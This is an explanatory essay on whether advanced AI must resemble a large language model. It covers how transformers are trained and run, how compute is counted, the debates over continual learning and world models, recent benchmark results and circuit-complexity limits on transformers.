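# Must advanced AI resemble a large language model? Design, energy use and mass production

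## What would it mean for a future AI to resemble a large language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually train further on human preferences and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer, an internal structure introduced in 2017. People who estimate how much computing power and electricity more advanced AI will need, or how many copies of it could run at once, take most of their numbers from LLMs. Their estimates are usually for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do essentially all the intellectual work a capable human can do. But AGI need not be an LLM, and it could resemble one in some respects and differ in others.

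### How a transformer writes

A neural network works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are frequent chunks of characters such as whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a non-technical guide for researchers. English text contains somewhat more tokens than words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

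The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and adds a signal for the token's position. At this stage "bank" has the same vector beside "river" as beside "deposit". The network then uses attention to distinguish the two senses. In each layer, it multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*, and converts the results into shares *a*(*i*,*j*) that add up to one. Each share is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in the key. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the values, Σ *a*(*i*,*j*)·*v*(*j*), to the vector of token *i*. A large share for "river" therefore moves the vector for "bank" towards the riverside sense.

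Each layer runs many such comparisons side by side and then sends every token separately through a small feed-forward network. These feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of the model's learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Models have from a dozen to more than a hundred layers. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this loop for every token the LLM writes.

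### Where the weights come from

In the first stage, pre-training, the network computes probabilities for the next token at every position in a text, and the training program looks up the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The loss is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct token at each position is already in the text.

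A transformer can do this for all positions of a passage at once. Earlier recurrent networks carried a memory from token to token, so they had to work in sequence. In their review of the field, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) identify this parallel training as the practical advantage that led to the transformer's adoption.

Pre-training yields a base model, which continues any text it is given, including an instruction. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, using the same loss. Next, human annotators rank alternative answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the LLM's weights to make answers that the second network scores highly more probable. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked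 automatically. The model writes out a long chain of working for a problem in mathematics or programming, a program tests the result, and training makes the successful chains more likely.

These later stages can change a good deal. Guruprakash and Krithika note that annotators preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the raw GPT-3, which had the same kind of architecture but 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. This shows that size alone is a poor guide to usefulness. It does not show that the smaller model stored as much knowledge as the larger one, because the annotators were judging how well the answers served the request.

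### The model in use

After training, developers freeze the weights. Running the finished model to get output is called inference, and nothing a user types during inference changes the weights. From the current session, the model has access only to the text in its context window, the span of tokens the network can process at once (400,000 for GPT-5, according to Barolo).

Much of what looks like action or memory comes from ordinary software around the model. If the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as to search the web or run some code, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. A system that repeats this cycle until it has finished a task is called an agent. The software can also fetch documents from a database or notes from earlier sessions and add them to the context.

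### Four things that can change separately

A future AI could differ from a large language model in its architecture, training goal, training data and hardware, and in whether it learns while in use.

A network's architecture, meaning how information flows between its parts, can be chosen separately from its training goal. Kaplan and colleagues trained an older recurrent design, as well as transformers, to predict the next token on the same web text. BERT, an early transformer, was instead trained to fill in masked words anywhere in a sentence, and its successor ELECTRA was trained to spot words that another network had swapped. Guruprakash and Krithika report that ELECTRA matched BERT's accuracy with a small fraction of the computing, a saving that came from the training goal. RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture, dropped one of its two training tasks, used roughly ten times more data and caught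 up with newer designs. From this, the two reviewers conclude that claims for new architectures are often confounded by differences in data and budget.

Frozen weights rule out continual learning, meaning lasting change to a system's own knowledge or skill while it is in use. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued in 2026 that modern LLMs lack continual learning and that no amount of material in the context window can really replace it. In the same comment, the reader quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, as believing that developers cannot achieve it by modifying the later stages of training either. Both claims are opinions not backed by a test. Continual learning might also require a new architecture, in which case these two changes would happen together after all.

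Hardware looks like the most independent of the four, since any computer can in principle run any network. In practice, some designs suit a given chip better than others. The transformer did well on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many small calculations at once. During training, GPUs can work on thousands of positions in parallel, but when the model writes text, it produces one token at a time.

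People who hold that LLMs will not lead to AGI may have any of these in mind. Byrnes himself expects that LLMs will always be bad at some things that a world-changing AI must do. In Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he compares them, in an update of June 2026, to chess engines, which beat their predecessors with every version and will still never take over the world. A commenter under the post objected that LLMs and transformers are different things and that at least three claims hide in the phrase:

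- The present transformer language model will never reach AGI merely by growing. New data, new training goals or added components might still get it there.
- A transformer trained on language modelling will never reach AGI. The fault here lies with text prediction, and the same architecture might succeed with another goal or with other kinds of data.
- A language model built as a transformer will never reach AGI. This leaves room for a language model with another architecture or training process.

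"Bigger transformers will not suffice", "text prediction will not suffice" and "language models will not suffice" are therefore different forecasts, and the last, taken literally, goes beyond anything on the commenter's list. Someone who doubts only that growth is enough can keep most of today's formulas for estimating computing needs, while someone who expects the transformer itself to be replaced needs new ones. Accepting all three claims need not mean that AGI is far off. Another participant in the discussion believed all of them, but added that the system he had in mind was not too different from those already in use.

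### Is an agent trained by reinforcement still "just" a language model?

The training goal has already shifted from next-token prediction towards reinforcement learning. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, writes that developers scaled up next-token training from 2018 to 2023, by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, he dates the turn to large-scale reinforcement learning to late 2024. Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, according to Kantrowitz (2026) in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. This describes one supplier's business and doesn't measure computing use. More directly, Cursor, which makes a programming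 assistant, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). This is a company's claim about its own product, relayed by a marketing blog, and it may not hold for other developers.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that reinforcement learning not only brings out abilities the base model already has but also lets models do tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of computing at inference. If so, the label "text predictor" leaves out one source of the models' abilities.

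The label "next-token predictor" is ambiguous. *Next token prediction is a misleading term* distinguishes the training exercise, in which the network guesses a known next token, from the way a finished model produces text by drawing one token at a time. An agent trained heavily with reinforcement learning still produces text this way, but its probabilities no longer estimate how a web page would continue. They are higher for whatever tended to earn reward. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that next-token training does not settle what goes on inside the trained network either. He compares it to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. His example is a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The researchers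 found that the network represents the character count as a helix in a six-dimensional space and makes comparisons by rotating it.

Alexander's argument undermines the inference that a system trained to predict text can only parrot text. It does not show that the mechanisms inside an LLM are enough for AGI, and it does not address the fact that the model's weights are frozen after training. Byrnes regards reinforcement from human feedback as a mere fine-tuning step in LLMs, whereas he thinks reinforcement is central in the brain. An agent trained this way is still an LLM in its architecture, hardware and lack of lasting learning, but it is no longer trained only to predict text.

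### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. It is used once per model, while the compute for inference grows with every token the model handles.

Nearly all the work in a transformer consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. For each token, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two floating-point operations (FLOP). A model with *N* parameters therefore needs about 2*N* FLOP per token.

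Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains the cost: the pass has to compute one set of slopes for the weights and another for the intermediate results between layers, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. That gives 2*N* + 2*N* + 2*N* = 6*N* per token, and for *D* training tokens

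training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

The factor of 6 has lasted, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of forecasting model performance, still uses it.

*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) follows a common recommendation of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a small model with 1 billion parameters would be trained on 20 billion tokens. Training then takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹⁰ = 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. A good GPU with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 30 per cent of that peak, would need between four and five days. Each token of output takes 2×10⁹ FLOP, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2×10¹². Training therefore takes as much computation as generating three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, in this case 60 billion. A popular model can generate more than that, at which point using it has taken more computation than training it.

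The rule also reproduces an official figure. The European Commission's guidance on its AI law gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports this model at 7.5×10²² FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

For many recent models, *N* must count only the active parameters, the weights that the network uses for a given token. These models split their feed-forward layers into many "experts", and a small router picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so processing a token takes about 7.4×10¹⁰ FLOP, an eighteenth of what the full count would suggest. All the parameters must still be held in memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)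 gives the example of Mixtral, a smaller model of this type, which needs about as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but must keep all 47 billion parameters loaded.

Both rules leave out the computation needed to compare tokens in attention. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of this extra computation to the rest is the context length divided by 12 times the vector length. With vectors of 10,000 numbers, it adds less than 1 per cent to the total at a context of 1,024 tokens but doubles the total at 120,000 tokens, which an agent on a long task can reach.

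Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because the model must generate attempts before it can train on them. Generating them takes 2*N* per token, and if the developer trains on all of them at 6*N*, the total is 8*N*. Chips also work less efficiently in this phase. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes, for its cost estimates, that they reach 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning.

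### Three arguments that rest on the answer

The energy argument is that AGI would need too much electricity to be practical. The mass-production argument is that most of the expense is in training, so whoever has trained one AGI could soon run a great many copies. The containment argument is that dangerous AI requires such large training runs that governments could prevent it by limiting big computing clusters.

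All three take something from the LLM pattern for granted, and a change of design can unsettle one while leaving another alone.

| What changes | Too much energy | Mass production | Containment by compute limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Disturbed: FLOP per token may rise or fall | Partly: the memory and compute for each copy change | Disturbed if training needs fewer FLOP |
| Training goal and data | Disturbed: the number of training tokens changes | Little: finished weights copy as before | Disturbed if less training is enough |
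| Learning while in use | Disturbed: running the system now includes training | Strongly: copies drift apart and need their own weights | Strongly: abilities can grow after the run that regulators counted |
| Hardware | Disturbed: joules per FLOP change | Disturbed: the supply of suitable chips sets the number of copies | Disturbed if the limits cover only certain chips |

Continual learning undermines the usual picture the most. If a system updated all *N* of its weights on every token by today's method, it would use 6*N* FLOP per token, compared with 2*N* for a frozen model, and a thousand copies with different histories could no longer share one set of weights. However, a developer could copy the most experienced of them, along with its skills.

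Containment depends most on the link between compute and ability, which regulators have already written into law. The European Union imposes extra duties on models whose training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. By the 6*ND* rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters exceeds that threshold when trained on more than about 17 trillion tokens. Byrnes thinks a pause on record-sized training runs would probably help if AGI turns out to be a scaled-up LLM but probably backfire otherwise, because researchers barred from scaling would work harder on finding better algorithms.

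## Can systems descended from today's language models become fully general?

Byrnes is one of several well-known researchers who expect language models to stop short of AGI, but they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks that text conveys too little about the physical world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that the models imitate people when they should be learning from the consequences of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, object that the models need a huge amount of practice to learn each skill. Byrnes points to the models' frozen weights. Fixing one of these faults might not fix the others.

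Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer, so we can't use that interest to judge who is right. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever have each started a company to look for something better than language models, while some of the most confident replies come from Anthropic, which sells them.

### Text as a picture of the world

To choose an action, an agent has to predict its consequences. Researchers call the internal mechanism that makes these predictions a world model. People build theirs largely by watching and handling things. A language model trained on text has only what people wrote down, and writers leave out much of what readers already know from physical experience. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, uses driving as its example. The article's author passed a driving test after about 50 supervised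 hours, but a language model that has memorised every book on driving still cannot drive.

AGI as defined here has to do intellectual work, so driving alone would not settle whether systems descended from language models can become fully general. LeCun's case also requires that intellectual work rest on the same kind of knowledge as driving. Advocates of world models claim that it does. They suspect that language models lack a good enough model of cause and effect to break down an aim such as entering a new market into steps and sub-steps.

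One reply is that transformers are not tied to text, since developers can cut images, sound and video into tokens and train the same kind of network on them. Another is that text may be enough. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that a network cannot predict trillions of tokens of text without building a model of the world the text describes. Sutton answered that such a network can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. The two predictions match for events that people have often described correctly, such as a glass being dropped, but they differ for events nobody has written about, which a general system would have to investigate for itself.

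Before he left Meta, LeCun said that scaling LLMs would not be enough to reach human-level AI, which leaves open the possibility that a language model with video data and a new training goal could reach it. In September 2026 he made a stronger claim, calling LLMs "not a viable path", according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

### Imitation and consequences

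Sutton objects that in pre-training, a network learns what a person wrote in a given situation but gets no feedback on whether it was a good thing to write, because text prediction has no goal outside the text. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the system can check what it has learned against what happens. Sutton adds that a deployed language model does not learn from a user's unexpected answer, because its weights stay the same. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, set out a similar programme with Sutton in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

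In the interview, Patel replied that developers already train language models by reinforcement, and that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had surely acquired the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where a computer can work out the consequences of each step, but denied that it carries over to the empirical world, where a system has to learn them. Patel then asked why a language model could not at least be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that nothing rules this out in principle, but that researchers who started from human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to those who relied on learning and computation. He admitted that he was speculating about why. His argument rests on the history of the field, so it does not show that the next attempt must fail.

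Reinforcement training has weakened the original complaint, since an agent trained to fix software does learn from whether the software runs. But people have to build the exercises. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton and his business partner Javed argue that the world will always contain more to learn than anyone can prepare exercises for. Javed's example is a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. A company would have to hire experts in the problem to generate training data for the drone, but would not need them if it learned from its own flights. When the interviewer objected that some makers of self-driving cars train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator against real roads.

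If engineers can correct the simulator, the method works, and the remaining objection is that every new field requires a lot of expert labour.

### How much practice does a skill take?

In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever illustrates his objection with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever compares language models to the first student but says they are more extreme, because developers collect every available problem and generate more. He thinks this helps to explain why a model can excel on a hard test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

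People learn from far less language than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years, or roughly 300 million tokens. The small model in the European Commission's example was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, about ten thousand times as many. Sutskever says evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics and programming. He infers that people have a better way of learning.

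The comparison is less one-sided after training. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 showed that a model whose weights no longer change can still learn a simple task from a few examples in its context. A developer also pays for the wasteful training only once and can then use the model everywhere. Inefficient learning is a serious obstacle only where data is scarce or the task keeps changing, though many jobs are like this.

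Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Sublime's *The AI Race* (2024) gives two examples from games. AlphaGo Zero played about 196 million games of Go against itself, which would take a person nearly 45,000 years at two hours a game. AlphaStar reached professional level at the video game StarCraft II, but at first it could play only one of the three sides, and only on familiar maps. Sublime concludes that deep neural networks in general are a poor basis for AGI, but these examples don't support so broad a conclusion, because each program learned a single game and had far narrower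 training than a language model.

### Can a frozen model keep learning?

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that a transformer with frozen weights cannot, in practice, imitate a program that keeps learning by changing its own weights. One such program learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement. It has one rule for choosing its next move and another for permanently adjusting its weights, and it plays better the longer it runs. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each of the program's moves, from the first random ones through a million rounds of learning, and then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program as it improves, the transformer would have to reproduce everything the program achieves by rewriting its weights, using only the temporary numbers it computes for each token. Byrnes considers this hopeless because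 the only practical way to find out where a large learning process leads is to run it, and then that process is doing the learning and the imitator is unnecessary.

He applies this to people with an invented character, Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory. It cannot imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would also work for someone who spends years building a field absent from the training data.

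The usual reply is that a model does not need new weights if it has a long enough context or good enough notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then put several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Nearly every sentence in such a textbook connects one unfamiliar concept with another, and eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who hasn't yet grasped matrices. Weeks of study change a student's brain so that she understands chapter five when she reaches it, whereas the model's weights stay the same throughout the book.

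A result computed in the seventh layer for one token cannot reach the fourth layer for a later token, so within a single pass the network can take only as many sequential steps as it has layers. A commenter on the post pointed out that writing removes this limit, because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer and a long chain of working can therefore contain many more steps. A capable model might write explanations of a matrix that suit its own early layers, and reinforcement learning could reward it for writing useful ones. Byrnes sees such notes as only more pages of textbook, which the network must again read with unchanged weights. A second commenter added that each step reduces a rich internal state to a single token.

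Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. His opponent agreed that present models would fail it, but disputed whether they would always fail. He also disputed whether success would be necessary, because automating AI research might not require concepts as deep as a new branch of mathematics.

Alternatively, developers could let the weights change. In the Sequoia Capital interview, the interviewer gave Javed the example of Cursor, which gathers data from many users of its programming assistant and uses it to update its autocomplete model. Javed accepted this as continual learning, but objected that it is inefficient and gives no user a model that has learned from that user alone. Updating a whole network on one example also tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks a better learning algorithm could cure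 it. In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI took another approach with Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of additional weights for the language model.

Models could also learn between generations. A million copies of one model could each collect a week's experience, and the developer could train the next model on the results. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long without outside help. A model trained on its own conclusions would absorb its mistakes along with its insights, grow more confident in both, and gradually get worse. In programming and formal mathematics, a computer can filter out the mistakes, but people invented mathematics without proof checkers. His opponents answer that agents could run experiments and consult people, so they would not be learning only from themselves. This narrows the disagreement to fields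 where checking an idea is slow, expensive or a matter of judgement.

People working on the problem at companies are more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning is easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Neither remark came with a published result. One participant in the online debate had long argued that context alone would not be enough, but he reported that this view had made his forecasts worse and that he now leaned towards expecting small changes, such as occasional fine-tuning, to be enough.

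### What happened on the tests

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. When the second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, the best models scored under 5 per cent.

In April 2025, a forecaster relied partly on those scores to predict that AGI would not exist or be imminent at the start of 2030. The forecaster wrote that, with GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and several later models all at zero, a chart of progress would be mostly "a flat line". Critics replied that some of the zeros were wrong or had not appeared in the published results, and that the rise from 0.8 to 4 per cent in about a year amounted to two doublings. The forecaster countered that anything grows fast from a small enough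 base.

The line later rose. In February 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro of 98 per cent on the first version and 77 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The inference from the flat line has therefore failed. But the forecaster had also said that even a perfect score would not demonstrate AGI, and the prediction about 2030 has yet to be settled.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim by acting. People can solve all of them. According to the April 2026 revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best frontier model at the release in March scored 0.50 per cent. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5*, published in July, reports a score of 30.16 per cent for the model of that name. A model's score can depend on its harness, the software that connects it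 to the game and decides what goes into its context. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

Only the 62.7 per cent score is comparable with the scores from March and July. The higher figure suggests that good management of the context, without any change to the weights, can make up most of the remaining gap on tasks of this length. This supports those who favour notes and long contexts. It doesn't refute Byrnes, because a small game has only a few rules to discover and doesn't require building concepts on top of other concepts. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

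AI improved just as quickly at mathematics. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains research-level problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent on 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on this set in September 2026 and afterwards solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4, but the corrections cannot account for a difference this large.

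These results matter less for Sutton's view than for others, since he had already set mathematics apart. They count more against the general expectation that models will fail as soon as a problem is new. Byrnes responds by defining familiar problems broadly. He argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do a programmer's eight-hour task by recombining what they knew, without learning anything. That may be true, but it makes his claim harder to test, because almost any success can be redescribed as recombination. A clearer test is whether models produce new concepts that others then build on, and in March 2026 Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree they had not. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unpublished model, many with machine-checked proofs. Mathematicians who have read them would have to judge how many contain a new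 concept rather than only a new proof.

### Where the sceptics still have evidence

Tests with known answers may overstate the models' general ability. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that developers draw on public tests when choosing exercises for reinforcement training, which raises scores without raising general ability to the same extent. Research is a better test, because nobody has the answer in advance and the agent must decide what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.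 Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves. Still, the agents managed the work that a computer can check but fell short where the work took judgement, as Sutton and Sutskever would expect.

Reliability is a second weakness. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can handle, estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, but only half the time. That success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people at OpenAI still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. These numbers have been improving fast, so they are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

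The inability to learn on the job is the gap that has changed least. Deployed models learn nothing from their conversations, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel connects this with the slow spread of AI through the economy. He sees an excuse for missing capabilities in the common explanation that firms always take time to adopt a technology. He cites Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy at once, and that a real AGI could do whatever they do. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since employers already have contracts, managers and laws suited to human newcomers. But newcomers also learn a firm's habits within months, which a model with fixed weights can do only through its notes.

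### What researchers expect

Sceptics most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, the society asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

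The question's wording limits what we can conclude from the answers. "Scaling up" excludes new components and new training goals, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting a language model with continual learning to succeed. "Current AI approaches" also covers more than language models. The answers predate every result on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 described above.

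*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) is a newer survey that covers when AGI might arrive, but not how it would be built. The median date among its experts is 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, a system must outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

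### Impossible, or merely expensive?

Several of the critics' claims are about efficiency. Sutskever expects reinforcement learning to improve with a value function, which estimates how well a task is going so that the system doesn't have to wait for the final result. He also says that developers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly. Chollet's definition is itself based on efficiency. Sutton accepts that one could start from human knowledge, but thinks that methods based on experience will overtake that approach. Javed even expects that his and Sutton's learning algorithms could produce a new large language model, if the developer used them to train it from the beginning.

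Byrnes makes a stronger claim, that no arrangement of frozen weights and notes could build science on concepts that nobody had at the start, as humanity did over thousands of years. But he says his argument about imitation does not prove that LLMs cannot reach superintelligence, and he has no firm opinion on whether they could take over most jobs without this ability. LeCun's recent statements also belong with the stronger claim. The publication Transformer adds that, with enough data and computing power, language models might reach AGI before any alternative is ready, even if an alternative would have been the better design.

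The two claims have different consequences for estimates of how much computing power and electricity AGI requires. If language models can reach AGI but another design could do so using less of both, the language models' requirements are an upper limit. If language models cannot reach AGI, their requirements set neither an upper nor a lower limit, because the system that succeeds might need far less or considerably more.

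## What does theory say about what different designs can compute?

The dispute over whether a frozen model can keep learning was partly about how many steps a transformer can take in a row. Computer scientists have proved theorems that answer this question precisely for transformers and their main rivals. These theorems describe what a network could compute with the best possible weights, but not whether training would find those weights.

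### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer can take only one sequential step per layer in each pass, so a longer input gives it more tokens to process in parallel but no more steps. This works well for a question such as whether most votes in a list are "yes", because the network can add up all the votes at once. It works poorly for calculations in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

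*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits of simple logic gates: AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) *k* of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The paper proves that circuits of this kind can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass, if the transformer's numbers have at most a few times log *n* bits of precision for an input of *n* tokens. Attention consists mainly of sums over earlier tokens, which threshold gates can compute in a fixed number of layers, however many terms there are.

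Keeping track of swaps probably lies outside TC⁰. Suppose balls 1 to 5 start in positions 1 to 5, in order, and a text lists instructions to swap the balls in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. Ball 5 moves to position 3 in the second swap and stays there. A person can track one ball through a list of any length by keeping a finger on its current position. But the order of the swaps affects the result, so a network can't find the ball just by counting swaps, as it could work out whether a light is on by counting flips of the switch.

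*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains why researchers use this puzzle as a test case. With five or more objects, it is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which allows circuit depth to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists doubt this, but nobody has disproved it. More useful tasks, such as following the variables in a computer program, involve the same puzzle.

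The limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs and may not be very restrictive in practice. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. If each round took four layers, a transformer with 80 layers would be deep enough for a million swaps.

### What writing out the steps adds

A model that writes down the arrangement of the balls after each swap avoids this problem. Each new pass only has to find the last arrangement and the next swap in the text, which takes a few layers.

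How much a transformer has to write before answering depends on the task. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for a slightly idealised transformer. The table applies their results to an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

| Written steps for *n* input tokens | For *n* = 1,000 | What the model can then solve |
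|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | Slightly more at best; they found no concrete problem where it helps |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Any task that needs only a fixed number of possible states, such as the five balls |
| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

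With no bound on the writing, a transformer can simulate any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

Every written token takes another 2*N* FLOP. For 1,000 swaps, with five tokens for each arrangement, the model writes 5,000 tokens. If each swap also takes about five tokens to describe, reading the list requires a similar amount of arithmetic, so writing the arrangements only doubles the total. The bigger drawback is the extra time, because a chip can read the list in parallel but must write the arrangements one after another. With *n* = 1,000, a chain of *n*² steps would take a million tokens, more than twice what fits into GPT-5's context window. Merrill and Sabharwal expect long polynomial chains to be impractical with a large transformer.

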